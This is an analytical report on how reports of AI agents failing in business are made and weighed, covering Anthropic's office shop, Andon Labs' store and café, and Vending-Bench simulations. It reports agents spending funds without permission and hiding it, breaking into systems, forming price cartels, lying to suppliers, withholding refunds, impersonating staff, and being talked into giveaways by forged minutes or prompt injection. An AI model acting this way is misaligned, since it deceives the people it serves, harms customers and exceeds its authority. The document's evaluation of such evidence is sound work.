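# Company reports of AI agents failing in business: how they are made and how much weight they deserve

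## What these reports are and who publishes them

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as email, a browser or a price list, that let it act as well as answer. Since 2025 the companies that build, test, use and protect agents have published many accounts of agents losing money in business by selling stock below cost, placing orders nobody approved or running up computing bills. One of the best known, *Project Vend* (2025) by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that its model, Claude, ran at a loss. Mandiant, Google's security firm, described an accounting agent at an unnamed client that ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

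Anthropic named itself and printed part of the instructions it had given the model. Mandiant did not name its client, so readers cannot ask the client anything. In both cases only the companies involved have the full records, and the same is true of most published accounts of this kind.

A few terms recur in all of these reports. The scaffold is the instructions, tools, memory and permissions that developers build around a model to make it an agent. In Anthropic's shop, it included web search, a note-keeping tool and control over the checkout prices. A vendor sells the model, the agent, or a product for testing or protecting agents. A deployer is the business that puts an agent to work on its own customers, stock or accounts. Anthropic was both vendor and deployer in its shop. A log is the stored, timestamped record of what an agent read, wrote and did. A case study is a published account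 of one event or deployment, chosen by its publisher.

Prompt injection is text that someone places where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a test in which the firm's staff put text too small for a person to see into an image, and the model acted on it.

### From the agent's action to print

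Somebody has to notice a failure before it can be reported, and that can take months. InfoQ (2026), in advice to engineers, explained that alerts tied to an agent's actions work at the moment of the action, while budget controls work only when the invoice arrives. A mistake that doesn't produce a surprising invoice may never be noticed. For example, when a shop agent sells an item for less than it paid, the customer is happy and the receipt looks normal.

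Organisations can fail to notice even serious incidents for weeks. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers used a stolen key to consume $600,000 worth of credits for AI models at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, and that nobody noticed for weeks. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to query. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, only when Hugging Face told it weeks later.

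A company also can't rely on the agent to admit what it did wrong. On 26 June 2026, one of OpenAI's research models, working on a training task, spent cryptocurrency from an account it had no permission to use. It left the source of the funds out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

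Once someone has noticed a failure, what they can establish depends on whose logs they can read. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which a customer tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer has an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. The retailer accepted a digital access token that the customer may have approved weeks earlier, and the provider's system never passed on the instruction not to buy. A company with only one of these records can describe its own part correctly and still be wrong about what happened overall.

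Business customers face a similar problem. A lawyers' guide in the National Law Review pointed out that the fault may lie in the model, the application, the hosting or the customer's own set-up. It advised customers to ask whether the provider logs the agent's activity, and to negotiate audit rights and notice of incidents. Without such terms, a customer may have to ask the vendor for evidence that the vendor was at fault.

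The company then decides whether to publish. OpenAI has explained its procedure in more detail than most. Under a framework it announced in September 2026, any employee can flag an incident and request disclosure, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). These priorities are sensible for research, but they make a familiar fault unlikely to be published, even if it keeps happening.

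Before the framework existed, OpenAI had already chosen not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public. Such decisions are part of selection, the process that determines which failures people notice, write up and publish. OpenAI's cases mostly concern unauthorised access and concealment, not trading losses, but a retailer whose agent sets wrong prices has at least as much freedom to refund its customers and keep quiet.

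Journalists then shorten what the company released. Anthropic had credited its AI shopkeeper with finding suppliers of unusual goods and refusing requests for harmful items. VentureBeat asked what could go wrong when an AI runs a shop and answered "everything". Press coverage changed the cryptocurrency episode more. The model had spent test currency, which has no real-world value. The Tom's Guide article explains this, but its headline refers to "stealing crypto". In Financiarul's Romanian account, *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, the headline mentions an unauthorised payment and the text describes a purchase. Anyone collecting headlines about agents and money would count this as a loss, though nobody lost real money.

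Retellings can also change what kind of evidence a story is. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of "real-world cautionary tales" from the accountancy body ICAEW, opens with a blackmail attempt that took place in a simulation, which is clear from the text but not from the title.

Finally, the story may enter a database such as the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which works from press articles. The monitor's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) includes a summary, marked as AI-generated, that refers to "multiple developers" and incidents that "affected users globally". The entry's explanation for the incident label treats the deletions, and the model's responsibility for them, as settled because an article stated them. Three days after the entry's date, Ticong's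 *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (2026) counted three developers and still used the word "allegedly". The OECD does warn readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view.

### Who publishes, and why

Six kinds of publisher produce nearly all of these reports. The table shows what each can usually see and what it stands to gain or lose.

| Publisher | What it can see | What it may gain | What it may lose |
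|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Everything the model wrote in the lab's own tests; much less of a customer's systems | A name for candour, influence on regulation, a low mark for the next model to beat | Customers' confidence; legal protection, if the account admits fault |
| Evaluation firms | The whole of any trial they set up | Attention, and demand for their tests | Access to the labs they depend on |
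| Deployers | Orders, stock, payments and complaints | The chance to give their version first | Customers, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Affected users | Their own instructions and the damage | Help, a refund, an audience | Their reputation for competence |
| Security firms | A client's systems, for as long as the job lasts | New clients for the service that would have prevented the failure | The client's trust, if readers can guess its name |
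| Journalists | What others show or tell them | Readers | Credibility, if the story falls apart |

A motive to publish affects which accounts exist and what lessons they include, though it does not make an account false. Mandiant's March edition recommends regular offensive testing as "the highest level of assurance", and Mandiant sells such testing. Its September edition names a Google Cloud product as an example of the controls readers need. Forcepoint, a data security company, warned that agents could run up huge bills and called for "circuit breakers" to stop them. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* repeated the warning and the remedies without citing any actual cases.

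Labs have a subtler commercial interest in these reports. After listing its AI shopkeeper's mistakes, Anthropic concluded that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon", because better scaffolds and models could probably fix most of the errors. That may well be right, but the conclusion also suits a company that sells models, and it is more optimistic than the shop's balance sheet would suggest.

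Some users, by contrast, publish accounts that make them look bad. According to ICAEW, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, watched an agent delete emails after she had told it to confirm before acting, and she called the episode her own "rookie mistake". People seldom invent stories in which they look careless at their own profession, so her admission makes the account somewhat more believable. It adds less support to her explanation that a very large inbox made the agent lose the original instruction, because she could be honest about the mistake and still be wrong about its cause.

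### Wrong prices and unapproved orders

Writers use "price manipulation" for two different things. Sometimes people talk an agent into wrong prices, and the deployer loses money. Anthropic recalled in December 2025 that its employees had goaded its shopkeeper agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In other accounts the agent rigs prices itself, for instance by agreeing with a competing seller to keep them high. The deployer may then profit while its customers overpay, and competition law becomes relevant. A good deal of bad pricing is neither. For example, Anthropic's agent also carelessly quoted prices without looking up what the goods cost.

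An "unauthorised order" is a purchase that the person or firm paying for it had not approved, whoever made it. This can happen in three ways.

- Nobody asked for approval. OpenAI's research model wrote in its reasoning that the funds it had found were "effectively abandoned", and went ahead on its own judgement.
- Someone, or some system, misread an approval. In Luitel's example the retailer's checkout treats a general permission from weeks ago as consent to buy this shirt today.
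- Someone obtained approval by deceit. Mandiant's testers persuaded an internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and it copied confidential code to an account they controlled, as Help Net Security reported. No money moved in that test, but an agent with a payment card is open to the same trick. Prompt injection belongs here too, and so would an agent that misled a manager into signing off a purchase.

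These failures therefore need different remedies. A rule that the agent must ask first would deal with the OpenAI case but would do little against a fraudster who supplies a convincing answer.

### Four claims inside one report

"Is it true?" is too coarse a question to put to a report of this kind, because the report usually contains four claims:

1. The event happened.
2. It happened as described.
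3. The agent caused it.
4. It is common.

Some reports describe events that may not have happened. The only source for AI Agents Directory's *AI Consultant Reveals Client Accidentally Spent $500M in a Month* is one consultant, who described an unnamed client that had set no limits on its employees' use of AI. NoCode.tech then used the story to warn people who deploy AI agents, although the spending in the original came from staff.

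Reports of an outage at Amazon in December 2025 conflict on both its scale and its cause. ICAEW's summary begins with Amazon's cloud service "taken out of commission" by Kiro, the company's AI coding assistant, but two sentences later describes a much smaller event, a 13-hour disruption to a single system for exploring costs. The Financial Times traced the disruption to the agent's attempt to resolve an issue by itself, while Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a wrongly set permission) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Amazon built the agent, sells it and was using it, so it had every reason to prefer that explanation. The explanation could still be correct, and in a sense both accounts could be, since an agent may do the damage because a person gave it too much access.

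The cause of a surprise bill is even less certain, because theft can produce one too. Thieves who steal a company's access to AI models can resell it and leave the company to pay. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports a case in which thieves made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The total on an invoice looks the same whether a thief or a looping agent ran it up, so a company can tell which it was only from the logs.

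These reports tend to claim that failures are common only at the end, often in half a sentence. Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, tells one story and then calls such bills "a rite of passage for engineering teams". Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, generalizes from the Mandiant client to "almost every expensive agent failure now landing". To support such a claim, a writer needs to know the total number of agents, tasks or transactions among which the failures occurred. OpenAI, to its credit, warned that its September disclosures do not reflect how often its models misbehave.

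The phrase "not independently verified" can apply to any one of the four claims. Independent verification means a check by someone who has access to the underlying records and no stake in the result. In the $500 million story, no one has independently verified that anything happened at all. There is little reason to doubt that Anthropic's shop existed or that its agent gave discounts, because Anthropic's employees bought from it. But the company suggests that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree to discounts, and Anthropic itself calls this speculation. An auditor who confirmed the accounting agent's bill would still not know how many other accounting agents ran that week without trouble.

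## Trials in real shops run by the companies themselves

In a staged trial, a company sets up a business, puts an AI agent in charge and publishes what happened. The goods and the money are real, but the company chooses the model, the instructions and the tools, and can step in at any time. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests what agents can do on their own, was involved in all the best-known trials. It built the system behind Anthropic's office shop and a copy for the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, and in 2026 it opened a shop and a café of its own. When the same failure occurs in several of these businesses, the cause may be a general weakness of AI models or only a flaw in Andon's scaffold.

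The trials differed in who could buy stock, which matters for any story about an agent's orders.

| Trial | Model | Who could buy stock | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, phase one (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Andon's staff, at the agent's request | Anthropic employees |
| Anthropic's offices, phase two (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | The agent, after checking with a human | Anthropic employees |
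| Wall Street Journal, first week (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | The agent, after a journalist's approval | Journalists |
| Wall Street Journal, later weeks (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The agent alone, up to $80 an order | Journalists |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The agent, with a debit card | The public |
| Andon Café, Stockholm (2026) | Google Gemini, later an OpenAI model | The agent | The public |

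### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic and Andon's first shop was a small fridge, stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. For about a month in early 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius decided what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Employees soon found that they could talk the agent into lower prices. It handed out discount codes, let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of the cubes, which it later sold at a loss. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since about 99% of the customers were staff. The agent praised the point and announced an end to discount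 codes, but within days it offered them again.

The agent also made mistakes without being persuaded by customers. For a while, it told them to send payments to a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the US, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

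The agent's email tool could not send real emails. When the agent wrote to a wholesaler, the message went to Andon, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Every order therefore went to people who knew about the experiment, and they supplied the goods. The trial is good evidence of what the agent would ask for, but not of how an ordinary supplier would have responded to a small office shop that suddenly wanted a lot of tungsten.

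Pretence in the set-up may also have affected the agent's behaviour. At the end of March 2025, it described a conversation with "Sarah" from Andon, who did not exist, and then claimed to be a person who would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic did not know what had triggered this, but acknowledged that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For example, the instructions described email when the agent was really communicating over Slack. An agent with an ordinary email account might never have behaved this way.

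### New tools and an AI chief executive

By the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop was doing much better. It had expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss had become rare. Anthropic gave much of the credit to a simple new requirement that the agent research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. The agent could also now see what it had paid for each item in stock, which could help it avoid selling below cost.

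Both explanations are plausible, but over the same period Anthropic had also brought in newer models, a web browser, software for tracking customers and a way to collect payment before ordering. It kept altering the system throughout, and admitted that there was no clean break between the phases. Some of the improvement may also have come from a change in the customers, because employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

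Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund or store credit can cost the shop the whole price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Cash would have looked like a successful control if Anthropic had published only the figures for discounts and giveaways. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, and pointed out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

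Neither agent noticed a legal problem when an engineer proposed a contract to buy 400 pounds of onions in January at a fixed price of $0.65 a pound. If onions cost more by then, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. A US law of 1958 specifically forbids such bets on the price of onions. Cash called the idea brilliant and cancelled it only after another employee mentioned the law.

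The agents could agree to a bad contract, but they could not pay for anything themselves. Anthropic had withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would have to check with a human before each purchase. The second phase therefore did not test whether an agent with a bank card would place orders nobody wanted, but it did show Claudius overstepping in ways that required no card. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir was now chief executive, based on votes that nobody had shown to exist, and the project's staff had to restore Cash to the job.

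### The newsroom trial

In November 2025 Anthropic invited outsiders to try the system. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks with a machine that started with $1,000 and relied on customers' honesty. Joanna Stern, the journalist hosting it, unpacked the deliveries and recorded the stock.

At first only a handful of colleagues could write to the agent, and it was strict, refusing to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another, Rob Barry, invented a company rule and demanded that the agent stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time a PlayStation, a live fish and some bottles of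 wine arrived, and the agent gave them all away.

The article describes the agent as having approved those purchases, but they came in the first week, when Stern had to approve every purchase. Even in the later weeks, when the agent could spend up to $80 without asking, a PlayStation would have been far over the limit. The journalists persuaded the agent to request silly items, and Stern approved them. That is a reasonable way to run a test, but a business would be wrong to read the story as a warning about agents spending on their own.

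The size of the loss is also a little unclear. The loss is hundreds of dollars in the headline, but in the text the machine was more than $1,000 in the red at the time of the giveaways. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation, which could explain the difference.

After the first week Anthropic brought in the newer model and Seymour Cash, and for a while the agents held firm on prices. Long then produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority and all profit-making. Claudius told Cash that the minutes looked like a fraud, and Cash demanded confirmation from people Long had named. After more discussion, Cash accepted the minutes anyway and everything became free again. A fixed minimum price in the checkout software, which no conversation could change, would probably have helped more than better fraud detection, since the agents had already detected the fraud.

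Anthropic and Andon suggested that the agent had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and lost track of its rules among the messages. A rerun with a shorter history would have tested this, but the article mentions none. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the version Anthropic's customers use. That makes the trial a poor guide to how often the commercial product would give in.

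Of the office trials, this one has the most trustworthy account of what happened. The journalists did not work for either company, they could check their own messages, and Anthropic could not choose which failures they wrote about. But they had a reason to prefer failures, because three weeks without problems would have made a dull article.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In Andon's own businesses, unlike in the office trials, the agents could spend money and most customers were not colleagues trying to trick them. In April 2026 Andon opened a shop called Andon Market on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Andon put $100,000 in a bank account, gave an agent named Luna a debit card and told Luna to make a profit.

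A New York Times reporter visited the shop in the first weeks, and The Star published the account as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). The shop had far too many candles. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff lavatory and then listed them as merchandise. Its mistakes in the staff schedule had closed the shop for three days. The shop had lost $13,000 by then, although Luna told the newspaper that things were going well. In a post from around the same time, *On Running a Real Business*, the agent wrote that revenue was growing and that it had founded a book club, which could both be true even though the shop was losing $1,000 a day.

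In Stockholm, Andon gave an agent called Mona a café and a budget of about $21,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quoted Andon's own post about the opening weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas filled a "Hall of Shame" shelf with such purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves.

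*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon again blamed the context window, saying that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. This would explain duplicate orders, but not the eggs, which would have been useless even if Mona had bought them only once.

Andon had given both agents the job of buying stock, so nobody had to approve each purchase. The toilet seat covers, eggs, PlayStation and tungsten cubes were therefore bad orders, but not unauthorised ones. None of the famous purchases in these trials is a clear case of an agent spending money without permission. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two café employees in emails to city regulators, a breach more serious than any of these purchases.

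How much the agents actually managed is harder to establish. In August 2026 several outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker, which overstates its role. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, while the worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon's staff told Luna to look up its own policy and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and Andon, the worker's legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

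Visitors to the shop reported something similar. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGATE, who thought that humans had to rubber-stamp every decision. It also quotes a clerk, Felix, who told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI held a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to avoid leaving the sales floor empty. If staff quietly correct an agent's mistakes, the shop's results will make the agent look better than it is, and Andon's logs of Luna's messages may not show the corrections.

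### Results since the summer

Neither business had made a profit by the autumn. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. A month later the SFGATE reporter wrote that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, which would be a loss of $40,000. Either someone confused the loss with the balance, or the two figures count different costs. Screens in the shop display its sales to the dollar, so visitors can check the sales but not what Andon counts as spending.

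The loss figure may include costs that Luna did not choose. If the account pays the rent, four months of it come to $30,000, nearly half of the larger loss, and the founders agreed to that rent before Luna started. The founders also left out price tags so that customers would have to phone Luna for prices. When the SFGATE reporter asked about a can of Olipop, a soft drink, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Felix was standing there but was not allowed to sell the can. Some customers must have given up, and those lost sales count against Luna even though the founders set the shop up this way.

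Luna did make mistakes that were plainly its own. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It also offered to send an employee an advance on her wages by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. Claudius, running on an older model, had invented a Venmo account a year earlier. The repeat suggests that newer models had not fully fixed the problem, but these are only two cases, both involving Andon.

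Press reports drew opposite conclusions from the café's early results. PYMNTS reported sales of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in the first two weeks and wrote that business had "boomed". Landymore, working from a sales figure of $5,700, wrote that the agent was driving the café out of business. Much of the early spending went on setting up, so the results did not firmly support either conclusion. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, focused more on workers' rights than on money.

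*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded the takings. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (Kenh14, 2026), a Vietnamese account of the café that month, gives one reason for the low sales. Mona had stopped ordering fresh food altogether because unsold pastries had gone to waste during the summer. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and people who came in for lunch walked out again.

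This has probably cost the café far more than the eggs did. The mistake is also more worrying for a business because each step looks sensible. Waste went down, as intended, and no single order was absurd enough for the Hall of Shame. Andon had switched Mona from Google's model to one from OpenAI along the way, so the café's record can't be attributed to either model.

### How far the results can be trusted

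The companies answer some of the criticism well. Anthropic argued that simulations, such as Andon's Vending-Bench, have limits, and that running a real shop had exposed the company to "the sheer variety of unexpected situations". Andon's founders agree. Lukas Petersson said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that the parts that don't work are fine because they show how far away full automation is.

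Trials like these don't need a control group to find failures. One forged set of minutes was enough to show that two agents could recognise a fraud and obey it anyway. It was fair that Anthropic's employees and the journalists tried to cheat, since real shops have dishonest customers too. The trials also led to repairs, such as showing Claudius what its stock had cost.

The trials give weaker support to claims about how often things go wrong or whether agents are improving. Seventy journalists competing to break a vending machine will make it fail more often than ordinary customers would, and nobody knows how much more often. Andon's shops serve the public, but they do not settle these questions either. Luna's reported mistakes were mostly about stock and staff, and the New York Times reporter found its prices steep. Luna may have been better than Claudius at resisting hagglers, or it may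 have met fewer of them.

Each shop also ran only once. One unlucky purchase early on, or one persistent customer, may affect how an agent acts for weeks, because the episode stays in its notes and messages. Running several copies of the same shop would show how much of the result was luck. Changing the model halfway makes the result even harder to interpret, but it is understandable. A company that wants to learn as much as possible from a three-year lease won't keep using an outdated model just to keep the experiment consistent.

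In its September 2026 announcement, translated into French in *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, Andon nevertheless says that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by late 2025, and that the shop and café improved as new models arrived. The claim about vending machines fits Anthropic's figures. But the tools and customers changed along with the models, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to better models. Around the same time, a Russian report, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), described the projects on Andon's platform as still unprofitable, without separating the vending machines from the rest.

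The lack of a human shopkeeper for comparison is a serious problem, because new shops and cafés often lose money in their first months, especially on an expensive street. A person with $100,000 and the same lease might have lost just as much. After the dismissal, Petersson told a reporter that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". He may well be right, but the trial didn't include a human boss. Andon could make the comparison without great expense by hiring a manager for a similar small shop, or letting one run the café for a few months, and publishing both sets of accounts.

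The companies also choose which incidents to report. Anthropic mentioned that many more had occurred than it described, and nobody has published a full list of orders for any of these shops. If Mona placed 500 orders and 490 were sensible, readers would still have heard mostly about the eggs. They would also have heard little about dull but expensive mistakes, such as paying slightly too much for milk every week. Publishing every order, with supplier names removed if necessary, would let outsiders work out how common the bad orders were and what they cost.

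Andon has little reason to be embarrassed by its agents' failures, unlike the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her emails. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and in September 2026 it began offering outsiders the platform that runs its shops. It gets publicity from funny failures and customers from improvements. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, called the shop a marketing tool and conceded that his own article was helping. Andon's candour about the toilet seat covers is therefore weak evidence that it is candid about everything else, though none of this suggests that it made that incident up.

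The people best placed to contradict Andon may be outsiders who never agreed to take part. Mona sent suppliers repeated emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" when it needed to undo an order. It also applied to the Stockholm police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Willison reasonably objected that such experiments steal strangers' time, and wanted a human to check any message that affects outsiders. These outsiders also hold records that Andon does not control, so a reporter who wanted to check its account of the café could start with the suppliers.

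Anthropic has since shown that a trial with real goods can include a comparison. In April 2026 it let Claude buy and sell on behalf of 69 employees, resulting in 186 deals worth about $4,000 (also reported in the French article on Andon's platform). Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and found that some agents did clearly better than others, but the participants could not detect the difference.

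## Simulated markets and controlled tests

In a simulation, everything outside the agent is software, including the customers, suppliers, weather and money. A company can therefore run the same shop five times, or change one thing and run it again. Nobody could do that with the café in Stockholm. But the company also writes the rules that the simulated customers and suppliers follow, and those rules can make the agent more or less likely to behave in a certain way.

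The best-known simulations of agents in business come from Andon Labs again. They have produced the most alarming reports of agents rigging prices themselves.

### How Vending-Bench works

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

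Andon made this version harder after running real machines. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson estimates that this is ten to a hundred times as long as some other tests of long tasks.

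OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. According to *Vending-Bench 2* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much. The estimate doesn't come from a person playing. Epoch AI takes its scores from Andon's leaderboard, so its listing isn't an independent check on them.

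Vending-Bench Arena adds competitors: several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. Andon scores each agent separately, so cooperating helps an agent only if it raises that agent's own balance. Agents can report a rival to management, but in the July 2026 games every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

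### How a price-fixing deal plays out

The Arena round of 24 July 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Human pseudonyms hid from the agents which model ran which machine, but not that their rivals were also AI. According to a summary on the Japanese site TechFeed, Sol proposed that nobody should charge less than $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale, then priced its own at $2.14.

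Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a one-cent cut can raise profit sharply. If all three machines had charged $2.15 and shared the customers equally, each would have made 65 cents a drink on a third of the sales. At $2.14, Sol could make 64 cents a drink on nearly all of them, almost tripling its profit until the others responded.

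Opus 5 noticed and accused Sol of manipulation, but it did not report it and matched the lower price. Sol then asked the management to punish Opus 5. Next, Opus 5 proposed that each machine sell different products, which would also have ended price competition. It turned down another price floor because the arrangement might break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Then it offered a truce in the price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable items.

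That deal never held, so customers kept getting low prices. In an earlier episode, a deal did hold. Claude Opus 4.8 received a proposal to coordinate prices and considered in its reasoning whether anyone would report it for collusion. It concluded that the simulation allowed it, agreed, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened competitors with a price war if they went below the agreed prices.

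The two episodes make one widely repeated count harder to interpret. Across its July games, Andon counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Some of this was plainly deceitful. Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while Kimi K3 lost out to cheaper rivals on both sides. But a truce in a price war is a promise to stop undercutting, so customers pay less when an agent breaks it. An agent that kept all its cartel agreements would have a perfect record on this measure and do customers more harm.

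### Five Claude models in 2026

Andon has tested most new Claude models and published what it found, good or bad. The table covers the models whose behaviour it described in most detail.

| Claude model | Price-fixing | Dealings with suppliers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel | Invented quotes and false claims of loyalty | Withheld, after promising some |
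| Opus 4.8 (May) | Some, but less than earlier models | No deception found | No false promises found |
| Fable 5 (June) | The only model to start cartels in five Arena games | Invented a competing quote | Considered not paying, because customers were simulated |
| Opus 5 (July) | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented quotes | Paid $8.54 in six games |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | None; rejected it about thirty times | Invented quotes and price histories | Refused |

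Opus 4.6 attracted the most press. Its cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it sent rivals to expensive suppliers, then later denied it, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It got 40% off from one supplier after telling it that it ordered 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also buying from others. The fan site Claude World, retelling Andon's post, quotes the model's review of its year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

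Three months later Andon found no deception of this kind in Opus 4.8, but the model was worse at running the shop. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it spent over $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". Later results don't support the conclusion that honest models are gullible and make less money. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon says never lied, has the highest score of all.

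Andon also tested an explanation for Opus 4.8's performance. It suspected that the model was thinking at such length that it kept filling its context window, which made the system condense its memory and lose details. When Andon lowered the reasoning effort from the highest setting, the model did much better. The newsroom trial had no rerun of this kind. Fable 5's score barely changed when Andon adjusted the same setting, so the result doesn't apply to every model.

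Andon Labs reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Fable 5 was the only model to start any cartels in its five Arena games. Andon thought five games were too few for a firm claim, so it did 24 more runs in its internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 4 of 12.

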